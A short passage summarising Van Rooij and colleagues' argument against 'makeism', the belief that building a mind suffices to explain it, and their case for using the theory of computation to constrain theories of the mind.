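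Van Rooij and colleagues are more hopeful about understanding minds than about building them. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it. They want researchers to use the theory of computation to state theories of the mind precisely and discard any that require computations no brain could carry out. They expect this to be slow, because they think nobody can automate explaining minds either. If this work succeeded completely, people would have a procedure they could program, so to be consistent they can hope only for a more general kind of understanding.
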